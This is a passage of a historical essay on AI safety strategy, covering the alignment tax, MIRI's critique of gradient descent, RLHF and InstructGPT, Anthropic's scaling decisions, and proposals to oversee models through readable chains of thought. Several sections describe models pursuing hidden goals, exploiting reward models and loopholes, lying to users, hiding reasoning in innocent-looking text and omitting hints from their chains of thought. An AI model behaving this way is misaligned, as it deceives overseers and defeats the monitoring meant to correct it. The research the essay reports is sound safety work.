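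Estimates of the tax vary even more. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning adds time*, compared a careful project with one that cuts every corner, assuming both have the same ideas and similar computers. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project took two years, the careful one would take at least a year more, twice the six-month lead in the example. That lead would be enough only if the careless project took a year or less.

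Yudkowsky based his estimate largely on other kinds of engineering. Space probes need much more checking because nobody can repair them after launch, and NASA has written nearly bug-free code for some projects at about 100 times the usual cost per line. His estimate covers a whole careful project, not just a change of architecture, so it is probably too high for the narrower case. For the whole project, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* concludes that a safety-conscious group would need a lead of more than a year.

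Leike reported that the delay had shrunk at OpenAI. Collecting examples and human ratings, training on them and testing the result took about nine months for GPT-3. Later the company could produce a pretty good model in three months, because it could reuse much of the data and code. But he warned against assuming the delay would keep shrinking, because at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models, and developers will need new ones for tasks that people struggle to judge.

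*Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a talk on alignment research in which Christiano distinguished two broad ways to respond to such a tax. People can find ways to pay it, by persuading developers or helping them to coordinate, or they can reduce it. They can reduce it by making existing algorithms easier to align, which is prosaic alignment, or by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align, which is another way of trying to influence architecture. Christiano gave MIRI as an example of this last approach.

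### MIRI's objection to current methods

At MIRI, Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out eight areas of research on aligning advanced systems built with ordinary machine learning. Many of these areas already interested researchers outside the institute. But MIRI's leaders doubted that such work would be enough. MIRI explained why in 2018, arguing that even if existing systems became much more reliable, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align in practice.

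The objection is to gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network. The network starts with more or less random numbers, and the training program repeatedly adjusts them a little in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. This can produce a very capable system without anyone understanding how it works. The 2018 account's main author, Nate Soares, compared it to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Developers might similarly train a system hard towards one goal and end up with a system that pursues another. It could behave well during training, because both goals lead to the same actions there, and then act differently when it has new options.

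If this is right, prosaic alignment only postpones the question of what to build. Researchers can patch one failure after another, but the developer will eventually have to stop or build something else, and by then it will have less time and a larger investment to protect. The comparison with evolution isn't enough to support this argument, though, because developers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can plan ahead, choose the training tasks, look inside the network and start again. MIRI's case depends on these advantages being too small to matter.

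In 2017 MIRI started looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the beginning. It did not aim to match modern machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of use, and admitted that its algorithms would not be classifying images of cats any time soon. This design had a very high alignment tax. Soares hoped the research would first clear up basic confusions, so that whoever built AGI would understand what they were doing.

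He also worried that publishing safety ideas might help the wrong people. Some ideas might be like interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each answer. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing an idea of that kind would be harmless. Probability theory, by contrast, helped people invent modern machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat by itself. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find, and the institute decided to keep most of its new results private by default.

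That policy made influence over developers even less likely. MIRI said that it was not trying to persuade the wider field, since plenty of other people were doing so, and that it would share its understanding once it had something clear enough to share. It expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. Developers could not adopt research they had never seen, and the project produced little that they could have adopted. In 2018 nobody on the project expected it to end soon. Two years later, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares's report that it had "largely failed".

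The failure is weak evidence about whether gradient descent is safe, since a small team could fail to find an alternative either way. But it matters for influence over developers, because MIRI was telling them their design was dangerous without having a better one to offer.

Christiano had answered the impossibility claim in 2016. Showing that nobody can align prosaic AGI requires ruling out every possible way of doing it, and he saw no argument that came close. He also thought a convincing demonstration of impossibility would be valuable, since it would help developers agree not to build such systems. *AN 80*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, identifies a further disagreement. Christiano thought the case for AI risk was not yet very compelling, so better arguments might change people's behaviour. MIRI thought the case was already compelling, and there is less reason to expect people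 who ignore a compelling argument to act on the next one.

Wei Dai, who had doubted MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI, was also sceptical of Christiano's plan. He expected no fundamental reason why safe AI is impossible, just a long list of messy reasons why it takes more time and money than unsafe AI. This seems the most troubling possibility for anyone who hopes that prosaic alignment will eventually settle which designs developers should pursue. Researchers would keep making progress and the remaining problems would keep looking solvable, so no one would ever have a clear negative result that might persuade a developer to change course.

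### The two positions in 2025 and 2026

MIRI (2024) called a catastrophe on the scale of extinction extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research, and turned to informing policymakers and the public. Scher and colleagues at MIRI repeat the objection to current methods with newer evidence. Engineers still can't adjust a model's numbers by hand to give it a particular goal, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. The agreement they propose would also restrict research on other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. This would include research on safer architectures until people had solved the alignment problem.

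Others still expect to make systems like today's safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The essay is part of his series on how people might control the motivations and options of increasingly powerful AIs well enough to use their work safely. His approach relies on the systems that developers are already building.

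Part of the disagreement is about what the success of language models implies. Early alignment researchers expected it to be very hard to explain human values to a machine, and language models turned out to understand them rather well. Seth Herd (2024), in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, considers this good news but expects AGI to differ from current models in ways that leave many problems unsolved. He also noticed that much of MIRI's pessimism is about people. Its leaders have sometimes said that even if alignment might be fairly easy, humanity would still have a good chance of getting it wrong, because competition makes clever people careless. A safer architecture wouldn't fix that carelessness. Herd adds that the two camps' public messages tend to cancel each other out, because one camp tells people that AGI must be stopped and the other that it can be made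 safe.

Christiano's forecast about methods has held up very well. The leading models of 2026 are still neural networks that developers train by gradient descent, and they do a great deal of work that only experts could do ten years ago. He also allowed that details such as architecture, which mattered little to the alignment proposals of 2016, might eventually become critically important. They became so once safety researchers came to rely on reading models' chains of thought. This gave researchers who had accepted the developers' design a reason to care when developers wanted to change it.

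## 2017 to 2022: safety researchers help build the dominant design

Christiano started full time at OpenAI in 2017 and began with the most obvious form of prosaic alignment, which is to have people judge what an AI does and train it to do more of what they like. This became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to help turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Over the same years, other safety-minded staff at OpenAI led the training of GPT-3 and then left to found Anthropic. Safety researchers clearly affected what developers built in this period, though people still argue about whether the effect was good.

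### Learning a goal from comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a score that a program can calculate. Video games have one, but nobody can write a formula for scrambling an egg well, and a robot that maximises a poor formula will do something its owner never wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a system to learn the score from people's preferences instead. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the danger of misaligned objectives as a reason for the work.

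Their system repeats three steps:

1. The agent tries things out, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices, and the agent trains to get a high score from the reward model.

The reward model gives each clip a total reward. If two clips have totals *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give 73%. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers the first total a little and raises the second.

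An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. A reward model learned to predict people's judgments, so they had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. After 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and one agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The team estimated that about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 in minimum-wage labour, plus roughly $25 in computing.

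Other researchers had been using human ratings to train agents since at least 2011, mostly on much simpler tasks. The 2017 team made the method work with deep networks at an affordable cost. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most of the machine learning researchers he had talked to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgment.

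### InstructGPT

Applying RLHF to language models took longer. Christiano tried a prototype in mid-2017 with an older type of network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, joined OpenAI that year and built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then ran the team until he left in early 2021.

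InstructGPT was the version that reached customers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they made it from GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers from a set of 13,000 prompts. Contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and the reward model learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractors had ranked higher. Finally, the model answered 31,000 prompts, and training made it more likely to give the kinds of answers that the reward model scored highly.

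A model can exploit a reward model by finding answers that the reward model overrates. To limit this, the team reduced the model's reward when it drifted too far from the version trained only to imitate the contractors. RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the last stage of training.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the full-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given some examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. So for the kinds of things customers asked for, some human feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences.

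InstructGPT's training method was less impressive as a safety method. The model made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the prompt contained all the relevant facts (21% against 41%), but it was no less biased. It usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm, and when told to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that it had learned their own and their contractors' preferences, which are not the same as human values.

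InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3. Its final training used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. That helps explain why the alignment tax was negative.

### The staff who scaled up language models

Safety-minded staff had more influence on the underlying model, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists their roles. Dario Amodei designed and led the research. Tom Brown and Ben Mann helped build the training system, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would bring further gains, and Jack Clark led the analysis of its effects on society. All six later joined Anthropic.

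The prediction came from their work on scaling laws. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as data and computing power didn't run short. They saw no sign that this trend was about to stop.

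The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. A transformer with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about the same number of parameters. The 6-layer model has only an eighth of the opaque serial depth, so it would have to put more of its reasoning into words, where people could read it. But by the paper's formula, closing a 3% gap takes a model about one and a half times as big, and hard reasoning may need depth in ways that predicting ordinary text does not. Developers learned that they could get better models by buying more computing power, without waiting for a cleverer design.

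According to Anthropic, people who worried about AI wanted to make it more powerful partly for the sake of safety. A footnote to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that scaling laws justified the cost of GPT-3, but that the team also wanted AIs that could read and write, because these would be easier to train on human values. Anthropic has an obvious interest in giving this account, but Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao something very similar in 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

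*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of this period, and it cites Hao's interview as evidence. Richard Ngo, who had earlier argued with Drexler about AI services, worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, so he knew many of the people involved. He believes Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. Irving supported scaling because his team had struggled to get smaller models to follow instructions.

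Irving then moved to DeepMind. Its leaders mostly expected AGI to come from agents that learned inside simulated worlds, and had paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving's arrival was the deciding factor in DeepMind's turn to language models. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy.

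This is the best evidence from the period that a safety researcher changed which kind of system a developer pursued. Some people at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than its existing plan, and others later turned this idea into a deliberate strategy. Irving's effect is harder to judge, because OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and DeepMind would surely have noticed it anyway. He probably brought the change forward by months rather than years.

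### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that OpenAI's leaders accepted the case for scaling but, in his group's view, didn't take the consequences seriously enough.

Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on the most capable models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having two AIs debate while a person judges, don't work on weak models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need evidence to prove it. Researchers who only rent access to another company's model can't retrain it or examine its internal workings. Anthropic admitted that this work could speed up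 dangerous technology, and said that for this reason it generally didn't publish its capabilities research.

Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by spring 2022 but kept it for research. Amodei says the company delayed the release by about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race, and so arguably gave up the chance to launch the first hit chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic made a real sacrifice for safety, but it changed only when Claude was released. The model was still a transformer trained with RLHF, like its rivals.

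The other hope was to set an example. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports Amodei's argument that a company can compete for customers in a way that starts a "race to the top" on safety. His usual example, which he repeated to Fortune (2025), is the responsible scaling policy, under which a company commits to stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and Amodei says the other companies followed within months. The timing supports his claim, though the British government was also asking companies for safety policies before its AI summit that November. These policies cover testing, security and release, so a developer can copy one without reconsidering its architecture.

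Anthropic could set an example only while its models were good enough for rivals to care about, and keeping them that good means training stronger ones. Ngo credits the company with holding Claude back. He also points out that it later moved from avoiding the frontier to advancing it, and that no employee publicly resigned over the change.

### Did RLHF speed up the race?

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argues that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution. It is hard to interest people in what might go wrong with human feedback if nobody has tried it. Trying it would also show which fears were justified, and more ambitious methods such as debate use the same parts.

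He says that safety researchers probably contributed a small share of AI progress, because they were a small share of the people working on AI and weren't trying to accelerate it. He also says that companies would have found other ways to make models behave, such as training them on examples of good conversations, and that somebody else would have developed RLHF eventually. In a footnote he added much later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early work on language models, sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

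Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. He also doubted that others would have developed the method soon, arguing that only Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, had set up its own version by the time ChatGPT came out. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, which came out two months before ChatGPT, although its leader, Irving, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

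Much of the dispute is about whether ChatGPT would have done nearly as well if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good answers. There are several pieces of evidence, none of them clean:

- **InstructGPT.** Ngo writes that people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model trained by imitation, but this is a misreading. The small model beat *plain* GPT-3. The fair comparison is between two models of 175 billion parameters, and there contractors preferred RLHF to imitation about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, though much smaller than the one Ngo describes.
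- **OpenAI's models of 2022.** The company sold one model without full RLHF and then another with it. Christiano thought the improvement was modest. One commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better. The two models may also have had different pretraining data.
- **Microsoft's Bing chatbot.** In early 2023 it became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF isn't good enough to sell. His claim that it lacked RLHF relied on a guess by Gwern.
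- **The product itself.** ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and most people had no idea how good language models had become. Christiano thinks this explains most of its success. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months.

Taken together, these suggest that RLHF made a noticeably better chatbot, and that a cruder one would still have surprised the world before long.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than they seemed to. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that, and guessed that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He guessed one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT release. Habryka thought this money did perhaps three to five times as much per dollar to hasten AGI as ordinary AI investment, which would raise Christiano's one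 or two weeks to between three and ten. Neither man had much evidence for these numbers. Habryka also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between the companies far worse.

Christiano also argued that some acceleration might be useful. If developers hold back for years while computers improve, they may later make a sudden jump that leaves no time to react. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. He would prefer that training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers would have less room to scale up suddenly. Ngo replies that work done earlier usually lets people do more work later. People in AI safety have used overhangs to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, and if all of these speed up, little is left to slow progress afterwards.

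### "Someone else would have done it"

Ngo's essay also covers far more than Christiano's estimate, which is about one man's work over four years. It includes GPT-3, DeepMind's language models, Anthropic and WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web. John Schulman led WebGPT, and ChatGPT later used much of its code. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as alignment research, on the grounds that a model that can look things up should be more honest.

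At all three companies, people with safety motives did much of this work, and many of them told themselves that somebody else would do it otherwise. Ngo's best point is that this other person was often another safety researcher. Suppose safety researchers lead the chatbot teams at three companies, and the teams are about two months apart. If one team stops, the next arrives two months later, so each team can truthfully say that it makes little difference. If all three stop, the wait for a fourth team, which may not have started yet, could be a year or more. Estimating the effect of only one person or team misses this longer delay.

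Ngo argues that people who say they are making AI safer, but keep making it more powerful, shouldn't be trusted with so much influence. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. He thinks Christiano's presence at OpenAI made the company's strategy look more reasonable than it was, and that Christiano should have criticised it in public. Ngo admits that he did no better himself. His account is partly a memoir, and he is openly angry with the field, so his reading of other people's motives deserves some caution. He has also withdrawn his criticism that Amodei should have held back the scaling laws paper.

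Researchers can keep promising ideas to themselves, but they get little reward for it. Ngo believes that a researcher known as Janus knew how to prompt a model to write a chain of thought more than a year before this became common, and kept fairly quiet to avoid speeding up AI development. Other people discovered the technique anyway. A member of a research group in Prague replied to Ngo that his group had also withheld promising ideas in 2023, and then had trouble raising money and keeping staff.

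### Did they change the design?

Safety researchers mostly made an existing design useful sooner. Google's researchers had introduced the transformer, and Alec Radford, whose work at OpenAI had no particular connection to alignment, had shown that pretraining one on ordinary text worked well. Safety-minded staff then showed that these models would keep improving with scale, trained larger ones, and made them pleasant to use. Without them, developers would very likely have built large transformers anyway, somewhat later. DeepMind is the partial exception, because it had a different plan and an outsider helped change it.

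Safety was a real reason for many of the people involved, but the companies also had commercial reasons, so it is impossible to tell how far OpenAI would have gone for safety alone. Keeping RLHF never required a sacrifice because it cost little and pleased customers. Anthropic did make a sacrifice by holding Claude back, and it released Claude once rivals had similar products.

This doesn't mean the models became safer in the way these researchers cared about. A reward model learns what people approve of, and people approve of some answers that are wrong or misleading. Christiano knew this from the start, and wanted RLHF to lay the groundwork for methods in which AIs help people judge work they can't check alone. Ngo says this next step mostly never happened, and he knows of only two principled attempts at OpenAI, neither of which got far. Anthropic moved towards having AIs supply the feedback,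 guided by written principles, an approach it calls constitutional AI. Anthropic sees this as the progress that RLHF made possible, while Ngo thinks it has left the company unable to tell reliably whether its models are deceiving it.

Safety researchers at OpenAI could get something built when it also improved the product, but they had much less success persuading the company to hold back. Christiano has told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. OpenAI adopted his training method but scaled up the models anyway.

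## 2022 to 2024: proposals to speed up designs judged safer

Christiano defended his work on RLHF partly by arguing that it had hardly sped AI up. Other researchers considered the bolder argument that speeding up the right kind of AI could be good. By 2022, language models could solve harder problems by writing a readable chain of thought. If this made them safer than what developers might otherwise build, perhaps people worried about AI should help improve them.

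### Overseeing what a model writes down

In 2022 Tamera Lanham, who was then in a training programme for new alignment researchers, proposed making a language model write out its reasoning and using that text to supervise it. An overseer who sees only the answers can't tell a well-meaning model from one that is behaving well for now, but reading the reasoning might reveal a plan to deceive someone before the model acts on it.

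Her plan had three parts:

1. **Test whether the written reasoning produces the answer.** A model could reach its answer some other way and then write a respectable explanation. Researchers can edit the text, so they can corrupt one of the steps and see whether the answer changes.
2. **Build models that pass the tests.** Lanham suggested giving a model fewer layers, so that it could do less reasoning internally and would have to write more of it down. She also suggested a second network that tries to guess the final answer from the model's internal numbers halfway through, and training the model so that the guesses fail.
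3. **Check the reasoning automatically.** Other programs would read it as the model worked, and block any action that followed from reasoning people disapproved of.

The second part makes this a proposal about architecture as well as monitoring. Lanham thought it important that such models be reasonably competitive with mainstream ones. She admitted that a model with fewer layers would fall short if the extra written reasoning didn't make up for the lost depth. She was also wary of training a model to write reasoning that people like, because it might learn to hide its real reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

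One commenter objected that a dangerous AI might have no hostile thoughts to catch. People who drive a species to extinction, the commenter argued, nearly always do it by changing its environment for some other purpose. Lanham agreed that her method wouldn't catch such an AI, and said she was only trying to deal with models that reason their way to deception or seizing power.

Ought, a non-profit building AI tools for reviewing scientific papers, made a related case for process-based systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together to improve a final score. In a process-based system, each part has a job that a person can understand, and people judge how well it does that job. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, a process-based system might search for papers, check whether each study was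 a randomised trial on similar people, and combine the good ones. The system has no final score to exploit, and it can also work on questions such as long-range forecasts, where the outcome arrives too late to train on.

Ought conceded that machine learning systems trained as a whole had usually beaten more structured ones, as Ngo had argued against Drexler. But it expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would want to switch to process-based systems for the most important uses. They could do so only if someone had already made those systems good enough.

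### Agents made from language models

In spring 2023 programmers became excited about AutoGPT, a program that turns a language model into a simple agent. It prompts the model to break the user's goal into smaller tasks, carries out the steps the model generates, such as web searches, and feeds the results back to the model to generate the next step. AutoGPT got stuck in loops and accomplished very little, but some alignment researchers liked the design.

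In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) called agents built from a language model and surrounding software "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". At each step, the language model suggests something that a person would probably approve of, given the goal, so nobody has to reduce the goal to a score that the system could exploit. The parts also communicate in text that people can read. If the surrounding software does more of the work, people can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which is less likely to be capable of elaborate deception.

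ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, had asked him to explain why he thought it should publish more of what it learned about agents. Publishing might help other people build better agents, but he guessed that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration. Policymakers and developers would be less likely to be taken by surprise. He worried even less about speeding up language-model agents, because he thought better ones were roughly neutral for safety, or slightly good.

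Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, was more enthusiastic. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, he compared a language model to a person who uses language superbly and automatically but can't stop to think, remember past events or stick to a goal. Software can supply these missing abilities. For example, if an agent fails to order a hairbrush, it can prompt the model to identify which part of the task was difficult, search its saved notes for similar orders and try again.

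The user writes the main goal in English and can include an instruction to avoid harm. The software can repeat both to the model as often as necessary and flag any plan that seems to conflict with them for human review. Herd thought the alignment tax might be very low, since keeping an agent to a practical goal takes most of the same work as keeping it to an ethical one.

He also preferred this design because people would probably build it anyway. Most of the other promising approaches he knew of required developers to train their models differently, and he couldn't see who would do that or why. He had many reservations, including that agents would produce far more text than anyone could read, that their goals might drift as they learned, and that the cost of running large models might push developers towards designs that didn't reason in language at all.

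### Which path should people boost?

Zach Stein-Perlman, another researcher interested in AI strategy, asked the general question of which paths to powerful AI people should boost. The strategy behind the question is to use capabilities research to make the safer path more capable or cheaper, so that even developers with no interest in safety choose it. Nobody would have to convince them that the other path was dangerous. This applies differential technological development to the design of AGI.

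Whether it works depends on a few quantities, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose developers will build AGI in one of two ways. The risk of catastrophe is 30% on one path and 20% on the other, and they are equally likely to take either, so the total risk is 25%. A group of safety researchers then makes the safer design work better, which raises its chance of being the one developers choose from 50% to 52%. The total risk is now

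0.52 × 20% + 0.48 × 30% = 24.8%.

The effort has cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points. But the same work probably makes AGI arrive sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. If that adds 0.3 points of risk, the total rises from 25% to 25.1%, and the researchers have done harm. Each percentage point they add to the chance that developers choose the safer path lowers the risk by 0.1 points, so to break even they would have to raise that chance by three points, to 53%.

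In general, the effort helps only if

shift in the choice × difference in risk > risk added by acceleration.

Nobody knows any of these quantities for a real design, but the formula is still useful because it separates the ways the strategy can fail.

### The cost of acceleration

Christiano thought acceleration was less harmful than it seemed, because of the overhang argument he had also made about RLHF. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and much less on the software around them, which left easy improvements that someone could later make quickly.

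He guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, because fewer easy improvements would remain. He also guessed that a day was worth at least twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because researchers could study those systems directly and governments would be paying attention. At double value, the half day regained exactly makes up for the day lost. But he was sympathetic to estimates of the later slowdown from zero to 0.9 days. At zero the world loses the day, and at 0.9 it gains the equivalent of 0.8 days, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

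He still said that he would "strongly discourage" anyone from speeding up these agents to improve safety. Capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a few more people would make little difference. If a developer would have found an improvement next month anyway, a researcher who finds it today barely affects which path is chosen or how soon AGI arrives. The work therefore isn't very harmful, but it is a poor use of a safety researcher's time.

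An idea that nobody else would have found for years could do much more good or harm. Herd says that he and probably many others avoided discussing how to turn language models into agents for fear of hastening AGI. After AutoGPT appeared, he saw little reason to stay quiet. He also found that avoiding the subject had kept him from thinking through what it might mean for safety.

### Is written reasoning really safer?

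The example assumed that researchers know which path is safer and by how much. If the true difference in risk is only 4 points, the shift needed to break even rises from 3 points to 7.5. If they are wrong about which path is safer, any success in shifting developers toward the path they favor increases the risk.

Lanham later joined Anthropic, where she helped run the kind of test she had proposed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Brauner, Perez and colleagues altered models' chains of thought, for example by inserting mistakes, and measured how often the final answers changed. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise very capable models by reading that reasoning, although it may be partly because larger models can answer more of the test questions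 without writing any out.

In 2025 Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length by adding hints about the answer to questions and checking whether the chain of thought mentioned them. With the more worrying hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to information, Claude mentioned using the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

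One commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a LessWrong post about the study, thought the study had little bearing on the main hope for overseeing written reasoning, because using a hint takes almost no thought, while working out how to attack people without getting caught takes many steps in a row, which a model might have to write down. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* notes that people also leave out many of the influences on their decisions when they explain them. A chain of thought can therefore be incomplete and still help an overseer. But the commenter's argument holds only for architectures that limit how long a model can reason without writing.

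Researchers also disagreed about how to train the reasoning that models write out. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* described a result that seemed ideal for the strategy of promoting safer methods. The researchers generated many solutions to each maths problem and used a reward model to pick the best. A reward model trained on feedback about every step picked the right answer more often than one trained only on final answers, and its advantage grew with the number of solutions. Because feedback on each step also trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse, OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax" and hoped it would encourage developers to adopt the method.

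By September 2024 OpenAI was warning against training the chain of thought of its newest model to comply with company policy or please users, because the model had to be free to express its thoughts for anyone to monitor them. This warning is compatible with support for step-by-step feedback, since grading a step of algebra is different from punishing a suspicious thought. But both kinds of training shape the text that the overseer later has to trust, and researchers needed experience with real models to see how much the difference mattered. A group that promoted every kind of step-by-step feedback in 2023 might have promoted some that made monitoring worse.

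### Training that removes the safe feature

A developer can also adopt the safer design and then train away whatever made it safe. If there is a 50% chance of this, and the safer path then becomes as risky as the other, the expected difference in risk in the example falls from 10 points to 5. To break even, the researchers would need to raise the probability that the developer chooses the safer design by six points. If the developer is certain to remove the safety feature, the researchers cannot break even, however much they influence the choice.

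Oliver Habryka raised this problem in the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He agreed that sharing such information was probably good overall, but thought Christiano was praising a kind of agent that developers wouldn't keep building. Habryka expected them to give models long, complicated tasks and use reinforcement learning to reward the results. This training would not particularly encourage models to divide their work into steps people could follow. He considered this approach one of the worst ways to develop AI if the aim was to make it easy to align.

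Christiano replied that training on results would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than RLHF had made. He offered to bet that models would gain more and more from thinking in text compared with answering immediately.

Habryka and Christiano were each partly right. Reinforcement learning made an enormous difference, as Habryka had expected, but it did so by improving the chain of thought, so the advantage of thinking in text grew, as Christiano had expected. Habryka had also predicted that models would increasingly do the same reasoning internally. A later commenter thought the evidence had largely refuted this "as long as transformers remain the dominant architecture", because transformers were still unreliable at combining even two facts without writing anything down. Someone replied that strange things were already appearing in DeepSeek's chains of thought.

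Christiano didn't expect developers to leave all the reasoning in the text either. He guessed that human-level AI that relied on written reasoning would probably be uncompetitive. He preferred to let a model find better answers by thinking in text, then train it to produce those answers more directly, which moves some of the reasoning back inside the network. He wanted that training to judge the model's steps rather than their eventual results, and admitted that even this might not be competitive enough.

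*Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, written after the first reasoning models appeared, imagines a capabilities researcher who doubts that human language is the most efficient way for a machine to think, and so sees little reason to make a model write out all its reasoning. The incentive that led developers to adopt readable reasoning could as easily lead them to abandon it.

Some researchers have therefore looked for designs in which readable reasoning also takes less computing power. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes letting a model stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict. This saves computing power and limits how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down. Developers could adjust how strongly the model favours early stops, accepting some loss of accuracy where oversight matters most. According to the post,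 researchers had put comparatively little effort into keeping designs with latent reasoning from becoming the norm, perhaps because it wasn't clear what technical work would help.

### Why reasoning models wrote out their thoughts

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained specifically to reason in a long chain of thought, on 12 September 2024. The evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI's reasons for building it were different from those of the researchers who had wanted AI to think in readable text, although the release looked like a success for them.

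Researchers had been trying for years to make language models better at solving problems by having them write out steps. *Why we think* traces the work back to a 2017 collection of maths problems with written explanations, followed by "scratchpads" for intermediate results in 2021 and the term "chain of thought" in 2022. That year, researchers also found that telling a model to "think step by step" could make it much better at maths. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as a specialised extension of this trick.

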